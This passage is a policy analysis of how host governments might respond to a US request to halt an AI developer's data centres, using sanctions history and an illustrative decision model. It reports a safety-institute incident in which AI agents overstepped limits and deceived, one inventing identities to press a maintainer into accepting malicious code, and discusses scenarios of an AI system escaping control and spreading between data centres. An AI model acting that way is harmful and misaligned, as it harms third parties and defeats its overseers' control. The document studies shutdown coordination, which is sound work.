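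Governments that already have the legal power to act should also find it easier to join, and Norway is ahead of Britain on this. Ministers can act without clear authority, as France's did when they blocked TikTok and later lost in court, but an operator is more likely to comply without contesting an order if it is clearly lawful. Legal power would matter most in a suspected leak, where ministers might think the risk serious but not serious enough to justify breaking the law.

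Having a national AI developer predicts a government's reluctance less well than it seems to, because it gives France a reason to resist only some requests. A government without one can also be reluctant if it wants to promote local AI. Britain has no independent rival to OpenAI, but it tried to attract more of Anthropic's business after the Pentagon's designation. Google DeepMind is also based in London, so an order against Google could make Britain one of the slowest hosts to join instead of one of the quickest.

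A government can decide faster when one person makes the decision, but that person may still refuse. A French president could reject a US request even if a Norwegian cabinet agreed to help. Macron can't stand again in the presidential election in April 2027. Politicians at both ends of French politics attacked dependence on American AI in June, so his successor may be less willing to cooperate with Washington.

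## How fast have these governments joined earlier US-led campaigns?

These governments have usually taken months or years to join. Britain and the EU sanctioned Russia within two days in February 2022, but Germany took more than five years to act on an American request about Huawei. The UAE and Saudi Arabia never joined the sanctions on Russia. Companies often did what Washington wanted before their governments did, because they had American business to lose.

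The table covers five campaigns and shows the time from the first reported American request to the host's first binding act. For the Russia and Iran campaigns, the time starts instead at the event that set each one off.

| Campaign and host | Start | First binding act | Time taken | Cost to the host | American threat or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Britain | 21 Feb 2022 | 22 Feb 2022 | 1 day | Lost trade, dearer energy | None known |
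| Russia: EU | 21 Feb 2022 | 23 Feb 2022 | 2 days | The same, but heavier | None known |
| Russia: UAE and Saudi Arabia | 21 Feb 2022 | None | Never joined | Would have lost Russian money and help on oil prices | From Dec 2023, sanctions on foreign banks |
| Huawei: Britain | Nov 2018 | Oct 2022 | 47 months (policy decision after 20) | Up to £2 billion, slower 5G | Less shared intelligence |
| Huawei: Germany | Nov 2018 | July 2024 | 68 months | No official figure | Less shared intelligence |
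| Chip-making machines: Netherlands | About June 2022 | June 2023 | 13 months | Some sales to China | Possible US controls on Dutch machines |
| Iran: EU | 8 May 2018 | 7 Aug 2018, forbidding compliance | Refused after 3 months | At least €38 billion, borne by companies | Loss of the US market |
| Chinese ties: G42 in the UAE | Reportedly June 2023 | Nov 2023, by the company | 5 months | Up to $2 billion of hardware | American chips, Microsoft's $1.5 billion |

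### Sanctions on Russia

The EU can adopt sanctions within days, even though all 27 governments must agree to them. Russia recognised two breakaway regions of Ukraine on 21 February 2022 and invaded three days later. Britain froze the assets of five Russian banks on 22 February. The EU adopted a first round of sanctions on 23 February and three more by 2 March, according to European Movement Ireland. Ministers adopted the 25 February round, which covered finance, energy, transport and exports, one day after their leaders agreed on it, according to *Russia’s military aggression against Ukraine*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service.

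Officials had prepared much of the sanctions response before Russia invaded Ukraine. Washington had been sharing intelligence about the Russian build-up since November 2021, and it planned sanctions with its allies over the winter. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) lists the United States, Canada, Britain and the other G7 countries among those the EU cooperated with. Once Russia invaded, governments could also see the danger without relying on US intelligence. An AI system that had escaped control might leave no such visible evidence, and no government is known to have drafted an order for that case.

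The EU also started with the measures that hurt it least. It banned Russian coal in April and most Russian oil in June, but the oil ban took effect only in December, more than nine months after the invasion. Halting one developer's cluster would cost a host country far less than giving up Russian oil cost the EU, so the two-day response is the better comparison if the danger is as clear as it was in the invasion.

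The UAE abstained when the UN Security Council voted on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and neither it nor Saudi Arabia imposed sanctions. Both gained by staying out. Russians moved money and companies to Dubai, and Saudi Arabia wanted to keep managing oil output with Russia. In October 2022 OPEC+, the group of oil exporters that Saudi Arabia and Russia lead, cut its production target by two million barrels a day despite American lobbying.

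In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early studied how other countries responded to nearly a hundred sets of US sanctions from 1950 to the early 2000s. He found that the countries that profited by trading with the target were often US allies. These allies had strong commercial reasons to trade and expected Washington to tolerate it for the sake of the alliance. One of his case studies is the UAE, where Dubai's merchants traded heavily with Iran while American warships used the city's port.

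The UAE has been more helpful when Washington named a single target. On 10 May 2018, two days after Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, the US Treasury and Emirati authorities acted together against a currency-exchange network that was moving dollars to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In February 2023 the Treasury sanctioned MTS Bank, a Russian bank with a branch in Abu Dhabi. Five weeks later the Emirati central bank cancelled the branch's licence and gave it six months to close.

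A request to stop one developer would be more like these cases than like general sanctions on Russia, because the UAE could agree and keep the rest of its trade. But OpenAI would be important to the Emirati economy, unlike the exchange network and the bank.

### Huawei in Britain and Germany

By November 2018, American officials were urging allies to avoid equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, fearing that China could use it for spying. Meyer (2018), in *U.S. Urges Other Countries to Shun Huawei, Citing Espionage Risk*, lists Germany, Italy and Japan among the countries approached, and reports that the US government was considering more financial aid for those that agreed. A few months later, the US ambassador in Berlin warned in writing that Germany could lose some access to American intelligence if it gave Huawei contracts for its 5G mobile networks, according to CNN's *US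 warns Germany that using Huawei tech will come at a cost* (2019). The same week, Germany announced that it wouldn't bar any company from bidding.

The threat didn't persuade Britain either, although Britain relies on American intelligence more than Germany does. In January 2020 Britain kept Huawei out of the sensitive core of its 5G networks but let the company supply up to 35% of the rest.

Britain changed its policy because an American rule of May 2020 cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to rebuild its supply chain with parts the centre couldn't vouch for. On 14 July, 60 days after Washington announced the rule, ministers banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered existing equipment removed by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei to be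 removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*.

Oliver Dowden (2020), then the UK's digital secretary, told Parliament that the restrictions on Huawei would cost a total of up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. He warned that removing Huawei's equipment faster could disrupt mobile service. Parliament then had to pass a law, so the 35 operators received binding notices only in October 2022, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

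Washington could try the same approach with a data centre. If it stopped Nvidia from supporting a cluster, the host's own experts might decide that the site was no longer secure, which would give ministers a domestic reason to close it. Sixty days was quick for a decision that cost so much but would be much too slow in an emergency.

In July 2024, Germany's Federal Ministry of the Interior finalized contracts with the three mobile operators. They must remove critical Huawei and ZTE parts from their core networks by the end of 2026 and replace the two companies' management systems in the rest of their networks by the end of 2029, according to the ministry's *Greater security and technological sovereignty for the German 5G mobile network* (2024). Deutsche Telekom calls this a "voluntary commitment", though the contracts are binding. heise online's *5G Security Network* reports that the government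 has no figure for the operators' costs.

By then Germany had its own reasons. The interior minister, Nancy Faeser, cited sabotage, espionage and the need to avoid depending on a single source, "unlike in the past". Germany had lost most of its Russian gas two years earlier. It's therefore hard to see the contracts as a late response to the 2018 American request.

The removal periods are a poor guide to how quickly a host country could shut down a data centre. A mobile operator has to keep its customers' phones working while it replaces equipment, but a host country can cut the power to a cluster without installing a replacement first. The time the two governments took to decide is more relevant, and even Britain took 20 months.

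### Dutch chip-making machines

In 2020, the Dutch company ASML made about 91% of the world's sales of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. The Netherlands was already refusing to let ASML send its most advanced machines to China when an American official, Don Graves, visited in late May and early June 2022 and raised the subject of older models, according to Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022).

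The Dutch government announced new export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in March 2023, published them on 30 June, and put them into effect on 1 September (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The minister said the government had drafted the controls as precisely as possible to avoid disrupting the chip industry unnecessarily. A year later, the government extended them to more machines, again citing security (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

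The controls probably cost less than people had feared. Data Center Dynamics' *US pressures the Netherlands to ban ASML from selling more chip tech* estimated that a wide ban could cut ASML's global sales by 5 to 10%. But China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14.7% in 2021 to nearly a third in 2025, partly because Chinese companies bought as many permitted machines as they could. The share should fall to about 20% this year, while ASML's total sales are setting records.

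Washington got a faster result when it went to the company. Late in 2023 Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, called the Dutch government about ASML machines that were about to be shipped to China. Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly, and the company cancelled some of the shipments, according to the Miami Herald (2024). ASML said that the government had also partly revoked an export licence. A government hosting a data centre could similarly tell Washington to contact the operator and raise no objection when the machines were shut down, without ever having to announce a decision.

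The Dutch are now resisting the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip-making machines. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American controls to their equipment itself. The Dutch foreign ministry called applying American controls this way "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own.

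Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over a US bill to curb ASML's sales, though the cabinet is preparing for it to pass (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch MPs then wrote to Congress themselves (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

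The Dutch government cooperated, though slowly, as long as it could write the rules itself and present them as a matter of Dutch security. It objected much more strongly once Congress proposed to overrule it. The senators behind the bill are impatient with allies, but even they thought it reasonable to give them five months.

### Iran and the blocking statute

Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and gave foreign companies 90 to 180 days to end their business in Iran. The EU wanted to keep the deal and refused to join the American sanctions. It revived its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The updated version took effect on 7 August, according to EEAS's *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal enters into force* (2018). It forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions it lists without the Commission's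 permission. It also lets them sue for damages and makes foreign court rulings based on those sanctions void in the EU.

Large companies left Iran anyway. FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that supported the sanctions, counted 31 European and Asian members of the Fortune Global 500 that announced or hinted within four months that they would leave. The French oil company Total gave up its Iranian contract after a 60-day deadline for a US waiver passed, according to DW's *French energy giant Total officially pulls out of Iran*. The German carmaker Daimler pulled back just as the statute came into force, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *European Companies Continue to Withdraw from Iran*. SWIFT, the payments network based in Belgium, disconnected Iranian banks despite the EU's protests.

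Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, estimates that companies leaving Iran lost €38 billion or more in deals and profits, with French companies losing the most. The companies had far more to gain in the United States than in Iran, and many had American subsidiaries that Washington could penalise. Clingendael thinks they would have left Iran even if the sanctions had not formally applied outside the United States.

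France, Germany and Britain then set up INSTEX, a company to handle trade with Iran without dollars. They did not create it until January 2019, and it took another 14 months to complete its first transaction. By then they had limited it to humanitarian goods.

If the EU objected to an American order against a developer, it could use the blocking statute again by adding the American law behind the order to the statute's list. This would take about three months at the 2018 pace. The statute would then bind the Irish subsidiaries of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are legally European companies, but the parent companies in California would still obey the order.

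A court might intervene sooner. In November 2018 Deutsche Telekom cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg. The contracts were worth little to Telekom, which earned about half its revenue in the United States. Twelve days later a Hamburg court ordered the company to keep serving the bank until the normal notice period ended. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the statute covered such cancellations, but that judges must also weigh what obeying it would cost the company. A developer whose European operator had switched off its machines could seek a similar order and might have them running again within two weeks.

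European governments have also made a company defy Washington. In 1982 Ronald Reagan forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. France ordered Dresser France, which belonged to a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had built. Dresser France delivered them, and Washington barred American exports to it. Reagan lifted the pipeline ban that November.

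The compressors were in France, so the French government could give orders to the people holding them, but in 2018 it could hardly order Total to invest in Iran. A data centre with local staff and a usable copy of the model is more like the compressors, because the host government could give orders to the staff.

### G42's break with China

No public document shows when Washington first asked G42 to cut its Chinese ties. American officials reportedly raised those ties with Sheikh Tahnoun in June 2023. In October the Commerce Department began requiring licences for advanced chips going to the UAE, and in November G42 sold its shares in three Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

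G42 also removed its Chinese hardware, though a company representative admitted to CSIS that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched the removal, so the US government didn't have to rely only on G42's account.

The reward came more slowly. Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in April 2024, and late that year Washington reportedly approved the first chips, for a Microsoft-run site. Washington did not promote the UAE to Country Group A:5 until July 2026. In the meantime, G42 complained that the security rules made it expensive and were driving customers away. One Emirati official told CSIS that the government hesitated to break further with China until Washington explained how the UAE could earn a better export status.

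The Emirati government never had to issue an order because its national security adviser controls G42. That probably explains much of the speed. Selling some shares still took five months, though, and both sides had time to work out what G42 would get in return. They wouldn't have that time in an emergency, and the Emirati government might want the next promise in writing after having to wait a year for the first chips.

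### Why other governments join

The political scientist Lisa Martin examined 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992). She found that other countries cooperated more when the leading country accepted real costs itself, because this convinced them that it wouldn't abandon the effort and leave them exposed. They also cooperated more when an international institution had called for the sanctions. She studied the Soviet pipeline dispute in detail, in which the United States asked Europeans to break valuable contracts while American farmers kept selling grain to Moscow.

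She also studied the Falklands war of 1982, when the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned Argentine imports within two weeks of the invasion. Britain's membership helped because it let Britain link the ban to other negotiations, such as those over the Community's budget. Ireland and Italy dropped the ban in May, after the fighting became bloody.

Washington would easily meet Martin's first condition if it shut down an American developer, because it would damage one of the country's most valuable companies and hurt American customers more than anyone else. A host country could infer that Washington was serious, but not that the system was dangerous. The Pentagon was also serious when it blacklisted Anthropic, and that was over a contract.

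Martin's second condition is not met, because no international body has the authority to call for halting an AI developer. The agreements that the UAE and Qatar have signed with Washington also set up no procedure for halting one.

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, studied what happens after governments join. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), he used the standard dataset of twentieth-century sanctions to test competing explanations for why sanctions by several countries had often failed where one country acting alone had succeeded. He found that they failed mostly because governments agreed at first and then gave in to companies that wanted to trade with the target, unless an international organisation held them to their promises.

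Host governments would have little time to backslide during a shutdown of a few days. But Washington might also want every host to turn the developer away for years, and judging by Drezner's evidence, some government would eventually accept it. Early's work suggests that this could well be an American partner with a commercial economy and spare capacity, such as the UAE. Washington would have more leverage over the UAE than it had over Dubai's merchants, because a banned developer would be of little use to Abu Dhabi without new American chips.

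### What carries over to a data centre

The Iran case suggests that Washington would have a good chance with its easiest request, that a host let American companies obey an American order. The EU passed a law against complying with US sanctions on Iran, but it couldn't stop companies that valued the American market more than Iran's. Even a hostile European government would probably fail to keep OpenAI or Oracle at work on a site that Washington had told them to leave.

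Nscale would probably behave as Total did, because of its ties to Microsoft. Operators with little American business are harder to predict. A Norwegian landlord with one building and a long lease has less to fear from Washington, though its bank may have more to fear. Washington could find out in advance which operators depend on American customers, lenders and suppliers, and it would need the host government's help mainly with the others.

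American threats to governments have mostly failed in these cases. Germany ignored the warning about intelligence, and the MATCH Act has united much of Dutch politics against it. Companies gave way more readily because they could calculate the value of their American sales and had no voters to answer to. The British and Dutch governments acted when they could present the decision as their own, based on their own agencies' advice.

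That takes time unless the agencies have prepared. The sanctions on Russia show that preparation can shorten the public part of the decision to a day or two, even with 27 governments involved. A host government that had already agreed with Washington on what evidence it would need, who would examine it and who would compensate the operator might be able to act within hours. Without such an agreement, it would have to settle those questions while the AI system kept running.

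### Limits of the comparison

Every target in the table was foreign to the United States. Governments that excluded Huawei had to worry about Chinese retaliation, and Europe had to worry about its gas supply. A foreign power would be unlikely to punish a host for halting an American developer, which should make joining easier. But a host would also have more reason to suspect that American domestic politics was behind the request. The Anthropic order of June 2026 is the only recent case that targeted an American developer, and host governments had no role in it.

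None of these decisions had to be made within hours, either. Germany could take five years to decide on Huawei because another month's delay seemed to do it little harm. Its record doesn't show how quickly it would act against an AI system that was spreading from one data centre to the next. Even the two days the EU took in 2022 would be slow in that situation.

The cases are also well-known ones chosen for variety, not at random, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a given host would be to join. They probably make governments look slower than they are, because requests that allies resist can get years of press coverage, while an ally that quietly agrees may leave no public record.

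Police have sometimes cooperated faster. In January 2021, police in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and five other countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of hijacked computers, in one coordinated operation. They had spent a long time preparing it, and no government had invested in Emotet or relied on it.

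## When does waiting serve a host better than joining?

Earlier US-led campaigns mostly gave governments months to decide, but they might have only one night to answer a request to halt an AI system. Waiting is better if a halt would be expensive, a day of checking could well expose a false alarm, and the danger is developing slowly enough that a day's delay probably won't matter. If a halt is cheap, a host should usually join at once, even if it thinks the alarm is probably false.

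### A host deciding alone

A host that joins pays a cost. In return it lowers the chance of a disaster, if the danger is real, and escapes whatever Washington would do to a country that refused. A simple model needs five quantities:

- p is the host's belief that the danger is real, from 0 to 1.
- L is the host's own loss if disaster follows.
- q is the added chance of disaster, if the danger is real, when the host stays out.
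- C is the cost of joining.
- S is the American penalty for refusing.

Staying out has an expected cost of p × q × L, plus S. The host should therefore join if

pqL + S > C

which means that its belief must exceed a threshold of (C − S)/(qL).

All the inputs here are illustrative. Let L be $500 billion, roughly the annual GDP of Norway or the UAE, let q be 0.1, and let S be zero. If joining costs $10 billion, because the host has to turn the developer away permanently and loses other customers too, the threshold is 20%. If joining costs only $0.6 billion, about the cost of idling the full Stargate UAE cluster for a month, the threshold is 1.2%. A government that saw only a 2% chance that Washington was right should still agree to the month's halt.

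A penalty lowers the level of belief at which a host joins. With S at $4 billion, the threshold for the $10 billion request falls from 20% to 12%. If S exceeds C, the host joins even if it is certain that nothing is wrong. A Gulf government facing a short halt could easily be in this position, because its future chip supplies are worth far more than a month's rent. That suits Washington, but other governments, such as France's, would then learn nothing about the danger from seeing Abu Dhabi comply.

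L depends on why the United States asks the host to join. In a contract dispute there is no disaster to prevent, so the host only compares S with C. For a security leak, L might be $20 billion (again illustrative), and the threshold for the $0.6 billion halt would rise to 30%. Even certainty would not justify spending $10 billion.

Threats can also raise C. In February 2003, while Germany was refusing to support an invasion of Iraq, a German newspaper reported that Washington had decided to cut planned investments in its German bases. It also reported an American letter warning that firms such as Siemens would lose business in the United States if they kept exporting to Iraq, according to DW's *Munich Conference Opens With Sharp Differences Over Iraq* (2003). The head of a German trade federation feared losing a tenth of the country's exports to America. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder still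 refused. Polls that week showed 71% of Germans behind him, RFE/RL (2003) reported, so joining would have lost him a lot of support at home, and giving in to an open threat would probably have lost him more.

### Waiting a day

A host can also wait a day and then join unless it has learned that the alarm was false. Let r be the chance that a day's wait exposes a false alarm, if it is one. Let h be the chance that the day proves decisive if the danger is real, so that a halt tomorrow comes too late where a halt today would have worked. Waiting pays if

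(1 − p)rC > phL

The left side is the expected saving from not halting a harmless system, and the right side is the expected loss from acting late. With illustrative values of 0.2 for p, 0.3 for r and $10 billion for C, the left side is $2.4 billion and the right side is $100 billion times h. Waiting is the better choice only if h is below 2.4%. For the $0.6 billion halt, the limit is 0.14%, or about one chance in 700, so a host would need to be very sure that the danger would develop slowly.

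In this example, how fast the danger grows matters more than how large it is. Staying out altogether adds 10% to the chance of disaster. If that risk builds evenly over ten days, each day of waiting adds about 1%, and a host facing the $10 billion cost should wait. If it builds over two days, each day adds 5%, and the host should join tonight.

Waiting also becomes harder to justify over time, because each day of serious checking that fails to expose a false alarm makes the danger more likely to be real. In the example, belief rises from 20% to 26% after one day, 34% after two and 42% after three. The limit on h falls from 2.4% to 1.7%, then 1.2%, then 0.8%. At a steady risk of 1% a day, the host should wait three days and join on the fourth. A government that asks for another day each morning because it still has no proof would be reasoning backwards, provided its experts were really checking.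 If they weren't, r is zero and waiting is never better than joining.

### When several hosts have to act

The analysis so far assumes that the host's choice alone determines how likely a disaster is. If a dangerous system has copies in six countries and every copy has to stop, each host is pivotal only when the other five act, meaning that its own choice then determines whether the action succeeds. If one host holds out, the others bear the burdens of acting and the action still fails.

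Each host then needs assurance about the others. If a host thinks each of the other five has an independent 90% chance of acting, the chance that all five act is 59%, and the threshold for the $10 billion request rises from 20% to 34%. Doubt can also spread, because a host that hears another is wavering has less reason to act itself.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of whether NATO members would defend Denmark against American pressure over Greenland. The model has two stable outcomes, in which either all members enforce the alliance's rules or none do, depending on what they expect of one another. Smaller members hesitate because enforcing the rules means opposing the United States. In a US-led action against a developer, their fear of Washington would push them towards joining. By shutting down the developer's American sites first, Washington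 could also make hosts more confident that others would join.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two powers that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. In the "Trust" case, both would rather pause together than race together, but each is afraid of pausing alone. In the "Subversion" case, the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the weaker power keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. A host with empty data centres could be similarly tempted to stay out of the US-led action, because it would be the developer's only remaining landlord if every other country turned the developer away.

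A host has more reason to wait if the action can succeed with most of the hosts rather than all of them. Suppose six countries each host one of the developer's sites, and stopping any four sites would cripple the developer. One host's choice then affects the outcome only if exactly three of the other five join. If each of those five is independently 90% likely to join, the chance of that is about 7%, so the host will be tempted to leave the work to the others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this kind of free-riding, in which countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages.

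| Belief needed to join (illustrative) | Joining costs $10 billion | Joining costs $0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The host decides the outcome alone | 20% | 1.2% |
| All six hosts must act | 34% | 2% |
| Any four of the six are enough | No belief is high enough | 16% |

If three hosts free-ride, the action fails. Washington could reduce that risk by asking only the four hosts it needs. Each would then be pivotal if the other three acted, and the threshold for the cheap halt would fall from 16% to under 2%. But one refusal would make the plan fail. Where every site has to stop, Washington would do better to ask each host to promise to halt at a set hour if the others do.

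### Iraq in 2003

Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on the danger they perceive, which may not be the actual one. A host's perception would depend heavily on whether it trusted Washington's warning. The United States has previously asked allies to accept its intelligence on a grave danger, in its warnings about Iraq and about Russia, and many of them doubted both warnings.

In early February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. Three days later, at a conference in Munich, the German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, said "I am not convinced" and asked for more time for the UN weapons inspectors, who might expose a false alarm. In the model's terms, he thought r was high. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, thought h was high, and answered that doing nothing had risks too while Iraq pursued its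 weapons.

Germany's foreign intelligence service made its own assessment and concluded that Iraq posed no immediate military threat, RFE/RL reported. It doubted that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme and found no links to al-Qaeda. But it accepted that Iraq had turned trucks into mobile biological weapons laboratories, although none of the service's officers had seen inside one. Inspectors never found any, so the German service, though more sceptical, was also wrong about this.

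Evidence alone didn't determine what German politicians believed. DW reported that the opposition's foreign affairs spokesmen heard the same speech by Powell and said it had convinced them.

Waiting turned out to be right for Germany. Fischer returned to Munich a year later and said events had proved Germany's position correct, Dawn reported. In 2005 a US presidential commission concluded that American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It expected the damage to American credibility to take years to undo, according to the NZ Herald.

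### Russia in 2021 and 2022

The damage was still evident 18 years later, in mid-November 2021, when the US director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, told NATO ambassadors that Russia might invade Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) reports that Britain, Canada and the Baltic states agreed with her assessment, but French and German officials doubted it and allies asked for more proof. Washington supplied some but held back much of the raw intelligence because a leak could have exposed its sources.

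Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprinted investigation based on more than 100 interviews, quotes a European foreign minister who recalled the Americans saying, "You have to take our word for it." The minister had told Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, that they remembered 2003 and had believed Washington then.

Distrust was only part of the problem. The French ambassador in Kyiv said France had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. Paris and Berlin thought an invasion would fail, so they didn't expect him to try it. Governments could easily disagree about an AI system in the same way. Two governments might accept the same logs of a model breaking out of a test and still disagree about whether it would do anything harmful outside the test.

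Doubt was also safer for the officials concerned. Huw Dylan, a historian of intelligence at King's College London, told the investigation that analysts who predict something with massive implications have more to answer for if they are wrong. An adviser would have more to answer for after getting a $38 billion cluster shut down for nothing than after recommending another day of study, as many others would have done.

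This time the doubters were wrong. Chatham House's *The interconnected impacts of the Iraq war* (2023) suggests that the American and British governments may have restored faith in their intelligence by giving accurate warnings and sharing them openly. The Taipei Times article adds that many foreign services then wanted to work more closely with the CIA, but that it isn't clear whether this has lasted under Trump. Axios reported that after the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned about relying on American models, saying it is "never a good idea to have one option". But a country can distrust Washington as a supplier and still believe its warnings.

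The two cases show that an ally can be slow to believe a true American warning, even when the United States shares more intelligence than usual. A host can't tell from them whether to trust the next warning.

### Suspected motives

A warning should move a host's belief less if Washington might have issued it anyway. Suppose a host starts with a 5% belief that a particular model is out of control. It expects Washington to raise the alarm in 90% of cases where that is true and 10% of cases where it isn't. After a warning, its belief should rise to 32%. If the host suspects that politics or business is involved and puts the false-alarm rate at 30%, the same warning takes it only to 14%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

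That suspicion would stop the host from joining if joining cost $10 billion, where the threshold is 20%. It wouldn't change the host's decision on the $0.6 billion halt, so Washington could expect a brief pause even from a government that distrusted it.

Hosts would have reasons to be suspicious. An order against one developer sends customers to its rivals, and the report that prompted the June order came from Amazon, which sells its own AI models. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. It suggested that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, how to fix it, and whether other models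 had similar weaknesses. Applying the same test to every developer would help even more, because a test that also flagged developers friendly with the administration would be hard to dismiss as a vendetta.

### Disputed technical claims

A host should give little weight to the developer's denial alone, since a developer would probably deny a true charge too, and much more to a test that outsiders can repeat, such as the one Anthropic ran on weaker models in June. The company also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as a national security risk. A host that knew this would give the next such claim less weight.

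Governments had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is, which was part of the trouble. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to find. Washington and a host could then have a dispute about a score, which is easier to settle than a dispute about motives. The scale wouldn't cover a system that had escaped control.

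### A host's own tests

A test by the host's own experts can raise or lower its belief that the danger is real. Suppose the suspicious host starts at 14%, and its test finds trouble in 70% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. A bad result would raise its belief to about 53%, and a clean one would lower it to 5%. If joining costs $10 billion, the result determines whether the host should join. If joining costs $0.6 billion, the host should join whatever the result, because even 5% is well above the threshold of 1.2%. It should therefore halt the system first and test it afterwards.

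In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents with a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and with the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

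AISI had not seen autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world before, at least without specific prompting. But it warned that its set-up had partly caused the behaviour, that some of the tasks contained mistakes, and that the agents may have thought the scenario was fictional. Findings like these should make a British minister more willing to believe a warning about a similar model, although they wouldn't show that a copy running in Abu Dhabi had escaped.

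A clean test result would be weaker evidence than a bad one. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong. If that rate held and each run were independent, a hurried test of five runs would have a 31% chance of missing the problem. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on the 25th. A host that took a day to check Washington's claim might likewise be adding to several days in which nobody had noticed the problem.

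American testers may also have access that AISI lacks, as they did before the release of Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The US government could therefore have results that even the UK government couldn't check.

### Measures that would change the sums

Compensation would lower the host's cost, C. If Washington paid half of a $10 billion cost, the illustrative threshold would fall from 20% to 10%. The two sides would need to agree on the rate beforehand, because otherwise the host could hold out for more while the system was running.

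*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that a country far ahead in AI may not want to join a treaty with another AI power, but that the country behind could offer it enough concessions to change its mind. In US-led action against a developer, the stronger country would make the offer. Other hosts could also contribute. Leicht argues that allies who try to attract American developers together need to share the risks and benefits, because only some of them will get the data centres and the tax revenue. The same countries could share the cost of closing a data centre.

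A host whose ministries had lost their AI services might prefer computing power to money. New chips would take months to arrive and install, so a promise of replacements would be most useful to a host that had to turn a developer away permanently. For a short halt, Washington could arrange time on American cloud services within days. If the halt also left the disks untouched, the host would lose a few days of service in a false alarm but keep its tenant.

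Sharing test results early would reduce the need to wait. In late 2021 Washington needed about a month of briefings to get even limited agreement from skeptical NATO members, and an AI emergency might not allow a month. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of serious jailbreaks, and Washington could pass those notices and its own test results to hosts it might later ask to join. Their experts would then have less to find out after the request came. If r fell from 30% to 5% in the earlier example, waiting would be the better choice only if h were below 0.4%, down from 2.4%.

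Washington would have to accept some risk of leaks, because attackers can learn how to misuse a model from a report on how it fails. The Russian case suggests the risk can be worth taking. The steady release of intelligence didn't stop the invasion or convince Paris and Berlin that it was coming, but NDU Press (2023) argues that it helped start mobilising the collective response that followed.

### The objection that governments don't calculate

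Governments don't decide this way, and they couldn't fill in the numbers, because nobody knows q or L for an escaped AI system to within a factor of ten. Schröder had ruled out military action before the UN inspectors finished their work, and the opposition leader, Angela Merkel, accused him of acting for purely domestic reasons. A senior Ukrainian official recalled that many colleagues were uneasy in February 2022 but decided it was safest to agree with the president.

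Some of this behaviour fits the model if C includes political costs. Volodymyr Zelensky feared that preparing openly for war would cause a panic and wreck Ukraine's economy, so his cost of acting was high and he had reason to demand strong proof. But if any fear can count as a cost, the model can be made to fit any decision afterwards, and it is not much use for predicting when a particular government will agree.

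It is more useful for judging what to ask for and what to prepare, and its main result doesn't need exact numbers. For the $0.6 billion halt, the threshold stays below 20% as long as qL is above $3 billion, and the example used $50 billion. A host with a belief of 20% could therefore overestimate the danger sixteenfold and still be right to agree to a short halt.

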